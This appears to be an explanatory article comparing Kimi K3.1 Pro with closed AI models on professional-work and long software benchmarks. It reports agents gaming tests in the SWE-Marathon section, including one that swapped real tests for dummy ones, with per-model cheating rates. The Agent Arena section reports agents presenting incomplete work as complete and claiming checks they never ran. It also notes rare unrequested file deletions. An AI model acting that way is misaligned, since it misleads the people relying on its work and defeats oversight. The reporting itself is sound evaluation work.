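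The agent gets the files and nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code. It can't search the web, and a run fails if it exceeds 250 steps. Each task has one to ten true-or-false criteria, which cover only what the result must contain. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately, and the agent passes only if its result meets all of them. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 test judgments. It was also one of the models under test, but it made only one error in its own favour among the 84 criteria checked for this bias.

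One published task is to calculate the price-earnings ratio of the consumer health company Kenvue (KVUE) to two decimal places. The agent has to take the share price from a valuation model in the project files and divide it by the diluted earnings per share from the annual accounts. If it takes either number from the wrong place, the ratio is wrong and little else in the answer can earn credit.

Most answers in APEX-Agents are short. Only 58 tasks require a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the other 422 require a message. The tasks take less time than the projects behind Agents' Last Exam. Experts who hadn't seen the tasks before worked through 96 of them in an average of 1.37 hours per task.

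METR's curve gives Kimi K2 Thinking a success rate of roughly 40% on software tasks of that length, but the model passed 4.0% of tasks on APEX-Agents. One likely reason for the gap is that the experts tested draft tasks on leading closed models and then made the tasks harder. The agents also had to find the relevant facts among dozens of office files. A model's time horizon on software tasks seems to be a poor guide to how well it does an analyst's work.

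### Eight attempts at each task

APEX-Agents is one of the few sources of repeated results for open-weight models on professional work. Vidgen and colleagues ran each of eight models eight times on every task. The table shows the two open-weight models and three of the closed ones.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Average share of criteria met | Runs that exceeded 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
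| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 29.8% |

Kimi K2 Thinking solved about 69 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks at least once, but only one or two of them on all eight attempts. On the tasks each model solved at least once, Kimi succeeded in 28% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 65%. APEX-Agents suggests that agents differ little in consistency, because their ranking stays the same as the number of attempts grows. Kimi seems less consistent than that implies, although a model will also look less consistent on this measure if the tasks are harder for it.

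Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was far from dependable. In eight attempts at each task, it solved more than a third of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% all eight times. More than half of its correct answers came from the tasks it always solved, but a bank that had tried a task only once couldn't tell whether the model would solve it every time.

Almost 30% of Kimi's runs exceeded the 250-step limit, and Vidgen and colleagues found that it often got stuck repeating unproductive actions. It averaged 92 steps per run, compared with 19 for Opus 4.5. But these loops don't fully explain its low score, since only about 6% of the runs that stayed within the limit passed. Both open-weight models did best in law, where each passed about 8% of tasks. Kimi passed 1.2% of investment banking tasks.

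### Later APEX-Agents scores

Newer open-weight models have much higher scores, but their developers reported those scores themselves. In June, LLM Stats' *APEX-Agents* (2026), another page of collected results, listed self-reported scores of 27.9% for Kimi K2.6 and 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moonshot's tables later listed 41.0 for Kimi K3 and 69.4 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 73.5 for Claude Opus 5.5.

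The rise from 41.0 to 69.4 took about three months, and closed models' scores also rose steeply between the same two tables. Newer models probably explain some of this, but a change in the test could also raise every model's score. Switching from Pass@1 to the average share of criteria met, for example, would have lifted GPT-5.2 from 23.0% to 38.7% at launch without any change in the model. It is unconfirmed whether Moonshot changed the version, harness or metric, so we can't assume the whole 28-point rise is progress.

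The comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 is safer because both scores come from the same table, where Kimi is 4.1 points behind. If the scores are pass rates on all 480 tasks, Kimi failed about 147 and Opus about 127. The scores come without results from repeated runs, so it isn't known whether the newer Kimi models are still as erratic as K2 Thinking was.

### Public tasks and training on similar work

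Anyone can download all of APEX-Agents, including the reference answers and marking criteria. A developer could train on it directly, or a copy could get into the training data by accident. Developers can also commission new tasks in the same style. Vidgen and colleagues released the software for running the tasks too, and they point out that the share of criteria met is a useful training signal.

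Training on similar work is legitimate and may well make a model better at the job. A model that has practised on thousands of valuation exercises may be more useful to a bank, but its benchmark score will overstate how well it does on work that looks different, such as a firm's own unusual spreadsheets. The training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of this practice it had.

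Agents' Last Exam has better protection because most of its tasks are private and the organisers plan to replace the public ones about every six months. However, the version 1.1 leaderboard uses 122 public tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Snorkel AI's description of the official leaderboard as based on private tasks.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the public tasks represent the whole collection by running Opus 4.7 on every task, public and private. The fields where it did well on the public tasks were mostly those where it did well overall (a correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that the public tasks were well chosen, but later models may still have trained on them. The organisers could test for this by running Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals on the private tasks and checking whether Kimi does worse relative to the others than it did on the public ones.

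Small gaps between models' scores may also reflect their harnesses. Most of the leading models ran in their own developer's harness, and in the June tests, changing only the harness moved GPT-5.5's pass rate by up to 4.9 points and Opus 4.7's by up to 7.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2.5 points behind the leader in November, a smaller difference than either of those.

### How agents fail at these jobs

Sun and colleagues analysed the failed runs of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. One AI model wrote a report on each failure and another sorted the reports into categories. Of the failed runs that did not hit the time limit, 30% used the wrong strategy, for example by breaking an explicit instruction. In another 25% the agent lacked specialist knowledge, and in 17% it gave up early or left out part of the work. The other categories included output in the wrong format (10%), ordinary bugs (8%) and invented data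 (6%).

The paper concludes that the main obstacle is knowledge of the field, but its figures don't quite support this, since wrong strategies were more common than gaps in knowledge. The two are also hard to separate, because the sorting model classified mistakes by whether an expert would have avoided them, and an expert would avoid most mistakes.

In one published example, the agent had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a music file and a screenshot. It exported the music file but got zero because the other two were not confirmed to exist. In another, the agent had to reproduce a movement from a video lasting about 13.6 seconds, but its animation stopped after about four seconds.

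A failure on a radiology task would be harder to notice. The agent had to look at nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked each one correctly. It examined a few closely, then decided the rest using rules of thumb and the coordinates of the marks. It still filled in all three result tables for all nine patients. Someone who checked only whether the tables were complete would have accepted them, but the attempt scored 0.333.

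Agents also avoided the programs that professionals use. About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for software with a graphical interface, but most agents rarely used the mouse and screen tools and wrote scripts instead. Scripts can work, but one that approximates a specialist program may miss the calculations the job depends on.

On APEX-Agents, the three best models scored about five to seven points lower when they had to produce a file rather than a message. When Vidgen and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, the successful runs took about six fewer steps on average, which fits the idea that agents often fail by repeating steps without making progress. Agents deleted files without being asked in only 36 of the 30,720 runs, and Kimi K2 Thinking never did, but a single deletion in a client's folder could matter more than a wrong answer.

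The APEX-Agents findings come from models released in 2025, and the detailed analysis for Agents' Last Exam covers only Opus 4.7, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may fail in other ways.

### Parity and reliability

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 each passed 53 of the 122 jobs on Agents' Last Exam in November. They were at parity, but neither was reliable, since each failed 69 jobs. They also may not have passed the same jobs, and could have had none in common. A firm that replaced Opus with Kimi because of their equal scores could find that Kimi failed some jobs Opus had been completing and completed others that Opus had failed.

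Models are also more likely to score alike when a test is too hard for all of them. In the first version of Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier and Kimi K3 passed four. In the easiest tier of 67 tasks, Opus passed 36 and Kimi passed 26. Kimi was further behind on the tasks that agents could often complete, which are also the ones a firm would be most likely to delegate.

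For a firm deciding whether to use agents, the models' high failure rates matter more than the differences between them. If checking and redoing work takes as much effort as assumed earlier for METR's results, a 43.4% pass rate would save about 18% of the work and Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% would save 21%, compared with 55% at a pass rate of 80%. A firm can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines and save nearly as much work as with the best closed models, but someone still has to check every job.

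Agents' Last Exam doesn't show whether the 53 passes would be repeated if the tasks were run again. The team ran tasks three times for some of its June results, but it used the repeats to estimate how much partial scores varied and didn't report how often a task passed all three times.

The parity doesn't extend to all professional work either. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports results on 60 engineering tasks that test judgment, such as choosing a design for an unfamiliar system and spotting hidden risks. Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%. Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, scored 16.1%, so the gap isn't simply between open-weight and closed models. In Snorkel AI's insurance underwriting test, by contrast, GLM-5.3 came second and passed 30.4% of cases, a tenth of a point behind the closed model Grok 4.7.

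## Office work ranked by comparison in GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase and Agent Arena

Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents depend on a reference answer or a list of requirements. Judging which of two slide decks or strategy memos is better is often easier than listing everything a good one must contain. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranks models by such comparisons in GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost level with the best closed model on GDPval-AA but clearly behind it on AA-Briefcase. A third ranking, Agent Arena, uses people's reactions to agents they are using for their own work.

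### How GDPval-AA works

The tasks come from GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 collection of work from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one for audio technicians. The agent must draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band that shows each venue where to put the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers. The drummer, for example, needs a monitor at about the 10 o'clock position.

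According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts each of 220 tasks once, in a harness called Stirrup. The model can run code and browse the web, and it has 250 turns to hand in finished files or give up. Software then pairs two models' submissions for the same task and randomly labels them A and B. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) reads the task, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which submission is the better response. Early matches cover a broad mix of tasks, judges and opponents, while later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings because those results are the most informative.

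For OpenAI's main GDPval results, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. This directly tests whether the model's work is as good as an expert's, whereas a GDPval-AA rating mainly shows how a model compares with other models.

An earlier version of GDPval-AA put human experts' work at about 1,000 Elo, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. Kimi K3 scored 1,686 on that version in July, according to a table Moonshot AI published. Taken literally, that gap means the AI judges would prefer Kimi K3's work to an expert's 98% of the time, yet the model passed only 28.3% of the jobs in Agents' Last Exam that month. The two benchmarks use different jobs, but the AI judges' 98% figure is weak evidence that professionals would agree. The current version instead sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600,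 so it's unclear where human experts would now score.

### From comparisons to Elo scores

Elo ratings come from chess. Artificial Analysis finds the set of ratings that best fits all the match results, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If one model leads another by *D* points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

If ties count as half a win, a model's expected share of wins is 50% against a model with an equal rating and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. In the table ITHome printed in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,866 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,846. That 20-point lead gives Opus an expected share of 53%, which could mean 40% wins, 26% ties and 34% losses.

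By 26 November, Kimi's rating had risen to 1,856 while Opus's was still 1,866, which cuts Opus's expected share to 51%. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 37 points, so Opus's expected share could be between 46% and 57%, and the results don't show which of the two is better.

Elo scores from different versions of a test aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis changed the reference point between July and November, so the 160-point difference between Kimi K3's July score and K3.1 Pro's November score isn't evidence of progress.

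### How AA-Briefcase works

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four business projects, which industry experts designed to run over several weeks. Each week has two to five tasks, such as writing a memo or building a spreadsheet. The projects together contain thousands of files, including chat exports, interview transcripts and board papers, and the agent has to find what it needs in them. It gets up to 500 turns and has no internet access. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes the test as private, although a fifth project is public as a demonstration.

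The agent starts each task afresh, without its earlier submissions, rather than working continuously for weeks. Some later tasks come with standard versions of the earlier work. An agent that misreads the market in week one therefore doesn't build on that mistake in week three. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it also means that errors compound much less than they would in a real long project, which is much of what makes such projects hard.

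The score has three parts. AI judges mark each submission against a rubric of yes-or-no checks, some of which cover requirements hidden in the source files. They also compare pairs of submissions, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated matches and combines all three parts into one Elo score.

In ITHome's table, Opus 5.5 scored 1,803 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,678, so Opus would be expected to win 67% of comparisons between them. On 3 December the scores were 1,796 and 1,672, which still gives 67%. Kimi ranked twelfth in a list that counts each effort setting separately, or seventh if each model counts once.

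The 67% overstates how often a judge would actually choose Opus. Some of the matches are simulated, and the current version also allows for judges' mistakes. It assumes that a judge picks the better submission with probability *q*. If *p* is the share from the Elo formula, the judge's observed preference is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose judges choose one model 60% of the time and *q* is 0.9. Then *p* is 62.5%, and the model's estimated lead rises from 70 points to 89. Correcting for unreliable judges widens the estimated differences between models, though Artificial Analysis says it leaves their order largely unchanged.

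### Why the gap is larger on AA-Briefcase

Kimi is 125 points behind Opus on AA-Briefcase but only 20 behind on GDPval-AA. Stretching alone doesn't explain the difference, because it would also have increased Kimi's leads over weaker models, and the scores in ITHome's table show that those leads didn't grow.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead |
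|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | −20 | 1,803 | −125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,754 | +92 | 1,672 | +6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,573 | +273 | 1,569 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 1,746 | +100 | 1,570 | +108 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,650 | +196 | 1,507 | +171 |

Kimi does worse on AA-Briefcase relative to all three closed models, by 86 to 164 points. Its leads over the DeepSeek and Z.ai models change much less. The closed models seem to be better at something AA-Briefcase tests, and searching through a large, messy collection of files is an obvious candidate.

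Open-weight models don't always fall further behind on the longer test, AA-Briefcase. In July, the previous Kimi model, K3, trailed Claude Fable 5 by 61 points on GDPval-AA but by only 35 on AA-Briefcase. It also trailed GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA but was ahead of it on AA-Briefcase.

Training may account for some of the change. ITHome reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. GDPval's tasks are public and AA-Briefcase's are not, so practice on similar tasks would probably raise the GDPval-AA score more. Anthropic could equally have improved its models more on the kind of work in AA-Briefcase. The combined scores don't show which explanation is right, or whether Kimi loses mainly on correctness or on presentation.

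### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose two agents each draw a band's stage plot and both forget the drummer's monitor. If one plot has neater icons, the judge prefers it and that agent gains rating points, even though a venue that followed either plot would set up the stage wrongly. If the plots are equally neat, the judge records a tie, as it would for two perfect plots.

Elo ratings depend only on these relative results, so they would not change if every model became better or worse by the same amount. Kimi K3.1 Pro's near-tie with Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA is therefore consistent with Agents' Last Exam, where the two had similar pass rates and both failed most of the jobs.

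Work can get a high absolute score and still be unusable. In July, Kimi K3 met 94.6% of the criteria in Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The current version has a median of 55 criteria per task, so at that rate a typical set of documents would fail about three, and one of those could concern the clause that decides the case. Artificial Analysis has since changed the headline measure to give credit only for work that meets every criterion and contains no serious invented claim.

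GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase also run each task only once, so they don't measure consistency. Artificial Analysis reports pass^5 for a separate data-analysis test because, it argues, an analyst agent is useful only if nobody has to re-check its answers. The same is true of much of the work in GDPval-AA.

### Bias in AI judges

An AI judge may favour its own work or that of related models. In September, Arena, the company behind Agent Arena, reported that AI judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time.

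Some of that preference could be justified, since a strong model may have written the better response. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which makes it hard to tell bias from justified preference. The two are also hard to tell apart in office work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each made one of the three GDPval-AA judges, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, made none. A modest bias could account for Opus 5.5's 20-point lead over Kimi. If the two models' work were equally good, and two judges chose Opus 5.5 half the time while Claude Opus 5 chose it 59% of the time, the average would be 53%, enough to produce the whole lead. On AA-Briefcase, the Claude judge would have to choose Opus 5.5 practically every time to raise the average to 67%, so bias toward a model from the same developer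 is unlikely to explain that gap alone. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that having a judge from the same developer isn't decisive, since it is 273 points behind Kimi on GDPval-AA despite the OpenAI judge.

Artificial Analysis found very little of this kind of bias in the newer three-model panel that judges the current version of its legal test. But that panel applies pass-or-fail criteria, which leave less room for subjective judgment than choosing the better of two reports.

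More general evidence also supports pairwise ranking. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with accuracy rankings on tasks with known answers, which makes it less likely that the judges mostly reward style. This is weaker evidence for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as the stage plot. A judge can also rank models correctly while misjudging many individual documents.

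### How Agent Arena works

Agent Arena compares models on work that people bring to Arena's website, rather than on set tasks. Software randomly chooses which model runs the agent in each session, and Arena then compares how the sessions went. The random choice matters because people might otherwise give the hardest jobs to the strongest models, which would make those models look worse than they are.

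At its launch in June, the ranking combined five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- how quickly the agent recovered from its own command errors;
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates a model's average result and subtracts the average across all models, normally weighting each model equally. The "net improvement" is the average of these differences across the signals. If three models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions, their scores on that signal are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model joins and succeeds in 10%, the average drops to 40% and the first model's score doubles to +20, although its work hasn't changed. Like an Elo score, net improvement is relative, so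 it doesn't show how many jobs a model completed.

ITHome reported in early November that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its net improvement was +5.1%, up from +0.9% for Kimi K3.

| Signal | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Position among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Command reliability | +7.9% | first |
| Praise against complaints | +7.7% | — |
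| Response to corrections | +6.5% | first |
| User-confirmed success | +3.9% | fourth |

Of these four results, confirmed success comes closest to measuring whether the job got done. It is also Kimi's weakest result, and three other open-weight models did better on it. Kimi ranks first more because of its clean command-line work and how well it responds to users.

### Limits of the field evidence

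Users can only react to what they notice. An analyst who doesn't notice that a valuation uses last year's revenue might thank the agent and mark the task a success. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In a later study of 90,000 sessions, it found agents claiming to have done checks they never did. A model whose failures are hard to notice could therefore score higher on both praise and confirmed success.

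Many of the sessions are also shorter than a professional project. In one week that Arena analysed for the launch, about a quarter of sessions used no tools at all, and sessions averaged 16.5 tool calls. Fewer than 3% had what Arena called very long chains of tool calls. Writing and debugging code made up about 26% of the tasks, and creating documents made up 9%. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle an accountant's month-end close.

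The measures also keep changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the original score for corrections gave models no credit for getting things right the first time and gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn points. Arena changed that in September, and in October it replaced the measure of recovery from command errors with a measure of how often those errors happen. An AI judge now decides which failures are the agent's fault. Arena made another revision on 18 November, after ITHome's report, so Kimi's thirteenth place may not hold under the current method.

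Arena now describes an index of four signals and no longer lists the one for nonexistent tools. Kimi's results on those four average 6.5%. If its +5.1% score was an equal average of five signals, its result on the missing one was about −0.5%. Leaving that signal out would change other models' scores too, so Kimi's rank could rise or fall.

### Whether the field evidence agrees with the benchmarks

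Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models in Agent Arena, which is broadly consistent with its results on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where it does better than the DeepSeek and Z.ai models in ITHome's table. The Agent Arena result also supports the claim that K3.1 Pro is better than K3, which the Elo scores can't establish because their scales change.

Agent Arena gives less support to Kimi's near-tie with the best closed model. Kimi ranks thirteenth there, close to its twelfth place on AA-Briefcase but well below its third place on GDPval-AA. These positions aren't strictly comparable, because each list contains different models and settings, Arena covers a different mix of work, and a model can rank thirteenth while scoring only slightly below the first. Having professionals check the finished files from an independent sample of sessions would better test whether Kimi's work matches Opus's,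 and would also show how often either model's work was fit to use.

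## Multi-hour software projects in SWE-Marathon and related tests

People who use an agent can miss its mistakes, and a judge comparing two reports can miss the same mistake in both. Software is easier to check because a tester can run the finished program and see whether it does what it should. Several benchmarks now test agents this way on projects that would take a programmer days or weeks. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro does slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Marathon, which has some of the longest projects. But in the same table, Kimi scores less than half as high as Opus on ProgramBench, another test of building whole programs.

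### How SWE-Marathon works

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight involve rebuilding or extending an existing tool, for example by translating Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, into another programming language. Five involve building a working copy of a product such as Slack or Excel, five are in machine learning, and two are optimisation problems. Desai and several co-authors work for a company called Abundant, and the rest come from universities and other companies.

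The agent works in an isolated environment with written instructions and, for most projects, some tests that it can run any number of times. It has between two and ten hours, depending on the project, but isn't told the limit. The paper reports no token limit. Attempts averaged 27 million tokens, and the largest used 877 million. The model wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens. Most of the rest came from earlier work that the harness resent to the model at every step.

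When the agent stops, hidden tests decide whether it has solved the project, and passing most of them isn't enough. One project is to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The agent can practise on about 780 example programs. The final check uses about 900, including some the agent hasn't seen, and the compiler must handle all of them correctly without passing the work to an existing compiler. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after its compiler handled 778 of the 780 practice programs correctly, and it failed the project.

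For three of the product copies, an AI agent also tests the finished program in a browser. One copy of Slack passed the tests of its inner workings but failed because users couldn't get past the registration window.

Every project has a solution written by a person, so it can be solved. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30%. The open-weight models included Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1.

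Such a strict pass rate can make the agents look less useful than they are. A programmer who gets a compiler with two known faults may be able to fix it quickly, because the failed tests show where to look. The engineer who received a mix of simulated and guessed values in Agents' Last Exam had no such tests to go by. But many failed projects are far from finished. GLM-5.1 worked on a Java programming tool until its three hours ran out, and its result passed only 42.8% of the main tests.

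### Attempts to cheat the tests

Agents sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the work. In one attempt at the Kubernetes project, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the job was too big and wrote code that would replace the real tests with 3,005 dummy ones. Desai and colleagues found deliberate tricks like this in the work submitted in 132 runs, about 10% of the total. The benchmark's checks caught all 132 and scored them as failures, but others may have gone undetected.

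The rate of cheating varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 submitted a trick in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 5.5% for Kimi K2.6, 2% for GLM-5.1 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of GPT-5.5's failures therefore came from cheating, although it might have failed many of those projects anyway. The open-weight models cheated less than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cheated more than the Claude models, except for MiniMax M2.7, which never submitted a trick.

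### GLM-5.2 on short and long tests

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported that the model solved 13% of SWE-Marathon, compared with 26% for Opus 4.8. The two models were much closer on shorter coding tests. Floyd's *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon* lists GLM-5.2 at 62.1 and Opus 4.8 at 69.2 on SWE-bench Pro, and at 81.0 and 85.0 respectively on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

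*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems that may take a professional hours or days, such as fixing a fault that affects several files. Desai and colleagues report that agents take a median of 583 steps on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 2,347 on SWE-Marathon.

Floyd attributes the wider gap to compounding errors, which turn a small difference per step into a large one over a long job. The models' published scores allow a rough check of this idea. If solving a SWE-Marathon project were as hard as solving four SWE-bench Pro problems in a row, the predicted pass rate would be the SWE-bench Pro score raised to the fourth power.

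| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Four in a row | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 17% | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.1% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 12% | 12% |

The predictions are close, so a modest difference on shorter tasks could produce a twofold difference on long ones, even if GLM-5.2 has no special weakness on long tasks. But four is just the number that best fits these four models, and a real project isn't a chain of separate problems.

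The pattern also does not hold for other models. In Moonshot AI's July table, Kimi K3 scores 67.5 and GPT-5.5 scores 67.0 on DeepSWE, a test of shorter repository tasks, but on SWE-Marathon K3 scores 42.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 14.0. GPT-5.5's attempts to cheat may explain some of that difference.

GLM-5.2 did not fall behind on every long test. The first version of FrontierSWE had 17 projects, also meant to take agents hours. GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on it and Opus 4.8 scored 75.1. This is weaker evidence of equal ability than it looks, because the score seems to reflect how a model ranks against others rather than how many projects it finishes. Both models' scores fell by seven or eight points when Moonshot published recomputed results that included newer models. Two models could get the same score on such a scale even if only one of them tended to complete the projects.

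### Why Opus 4.8 rose from 26% to 40%

In Moonshot's July table, Kimi K3 scored 42.0 on SWE-Marathon and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0. Opus's score was 14 points higher than in June, although the model hadn't changed. The table below compares those results with the leaderboard scores that Floyd cites and the version 1.1 results that ITHome printed in November.

| Model | Leaderboard cited by Floyd | Moonshot, July | Moonshot, version 1.1 |
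|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 14.0% | — |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 13% | 13.0% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26% | 40.0% | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | 35.0% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 39.0% | — |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | — | 42.0% | — |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | — | — | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | — | — | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | — | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | — | — | 45.6% |
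| Claude Opus 5.5 | — | — | 46.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | — | — | 51.7% |

Moonshot itself ran Opus 4.8, using a version of the tasks from 9 July, shortly before the final version 1.1. It also adapted the tasks that need a graphics processor to Nvidia's H20 chip, giving them new software environments, speed targets and reference solutions but keeping the same checks for correctness and cheating.

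The change of chip is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because only four of the original 20 projects use a graphics processor. If Moonshot kept the original design of five runs per project, those four account for 20 of the 100 runs, and Opus would have had to pass 14 more of them than before for the chip to explain the whole rise. Changes to other tasks, a different version or setting of Claude Code (the harness in both cases), and chance may also have contributed. GPT-5.5 gained only two points, but Moonshot doesn't give the source of GPT-5.5's score, so the small gain doesn't show that the new tasks were as hard as the old ones.

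Opus's 14-point gain is larger than its 13-point lead over GLM-5.2 in June, so comparing scores from different runs of SWE-Marathon can be badly misleading. Moonshot took GLM-5.2's score of 13.0 from Z.ai's release post, so its table shows GLM 27 points behind Opus, compared with 13 in the earlier like-for-like comparison.

The comparison between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 is fairer because Moonshot ran both models on the same tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The two-point difference is still too small to show that either model is better.

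### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on version 1.1

K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 by 5.4 points on version 1.1. If that version still has 20 projects, the lead equals about one project, which could easily be chance. All six models in the table, including two other open-weight models, are within 12 points of each other. Moonshot AI produced these results itself, and nobody had independently checked them when it announced the model in October.

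Moonshot may also have changed how it ran the test. A hundred pass-or-fail runs give whole-number percentages, as in the July table, so 51.7 and 46.3 can't come from 100 such runs. Moonshot may have used a different number of projects or runs, left some runs out, or scored them differently. The differences between version 1.1 and the original are also unconfirmed, so the rise from K3's 42.0 to K3.1 Pro's 51.7 may not all be progress.

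Floyd predicted that the best open-weight model would stay at least ten points behind the best closed model on SWE-Marathon, or its replacement, until the end of 2026. If Moonshot's results are right, the gap was already less than ten points in July.

Taken at face value, K3.1 Pro's score of 51.7% means that an open-weight model can finish about half of a set of projects that take experts at least a week each. METR put the 50% time horizon of Kimi K2 Thinking, released a year earlier, at about an hour. But the score doesn't mean K3.1 Pro has a time horizon of 40 hours or more, because the human times are estimates and agents have several advantages on these projects. The instructions are precise, most projects come with practice tests, and many involve rebuilding well-known software whose code or documentation is public, so agents start with a more complete description of the finished product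 than most programmers get.

Training for long tasks may explain much of the improvement. GLM-5.1 solved 1% of SWE-Marathon, while GLM-5.2, which Z.ai presented as built for long tasks, solved 13%. *Marathoner* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a model with nine billion parameters, about 300 times fewer than Kimi K3, made by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B further on very long tasks. The paper reports that the model improved on Qwen3.5-9B on five long-task benchmarks and beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon and FrontierSWE. Gemini is a weak opponent on SWE-Marathon, since it submitted a trick in more than a fifth of its runs there. Even so, the improvement over Qwen3.5-9B suggests that post-training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it larger.

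### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro is far behind

Moonshot's other coding results for K3.1 Pro are much less even.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| Moonshot's long coding test | 61.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 58.8 | 51.5 | 45.5 |
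| ProgramBench | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 40.0 | 15.7 | 8.1 |

K3.1 Pro leads on SWE-Marathon and beats Opus on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, but it trails Opus by 33.5 points on ProgramBench and 25.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Task length alone can't explain this pattern.

GLM-5.3's results suggest that an easy test can hide differences between models, since models that can do nearly everything on it will have similar scores. In Moonshot's July table, GLM-5.2 was less than two points behind Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where every model scored above 82. On the harder version 4.0, GLM-5.3 is almost 25 points behind Opus 5.5. The models changed as well as the test, so the harder test may not explain all of the wider gap.

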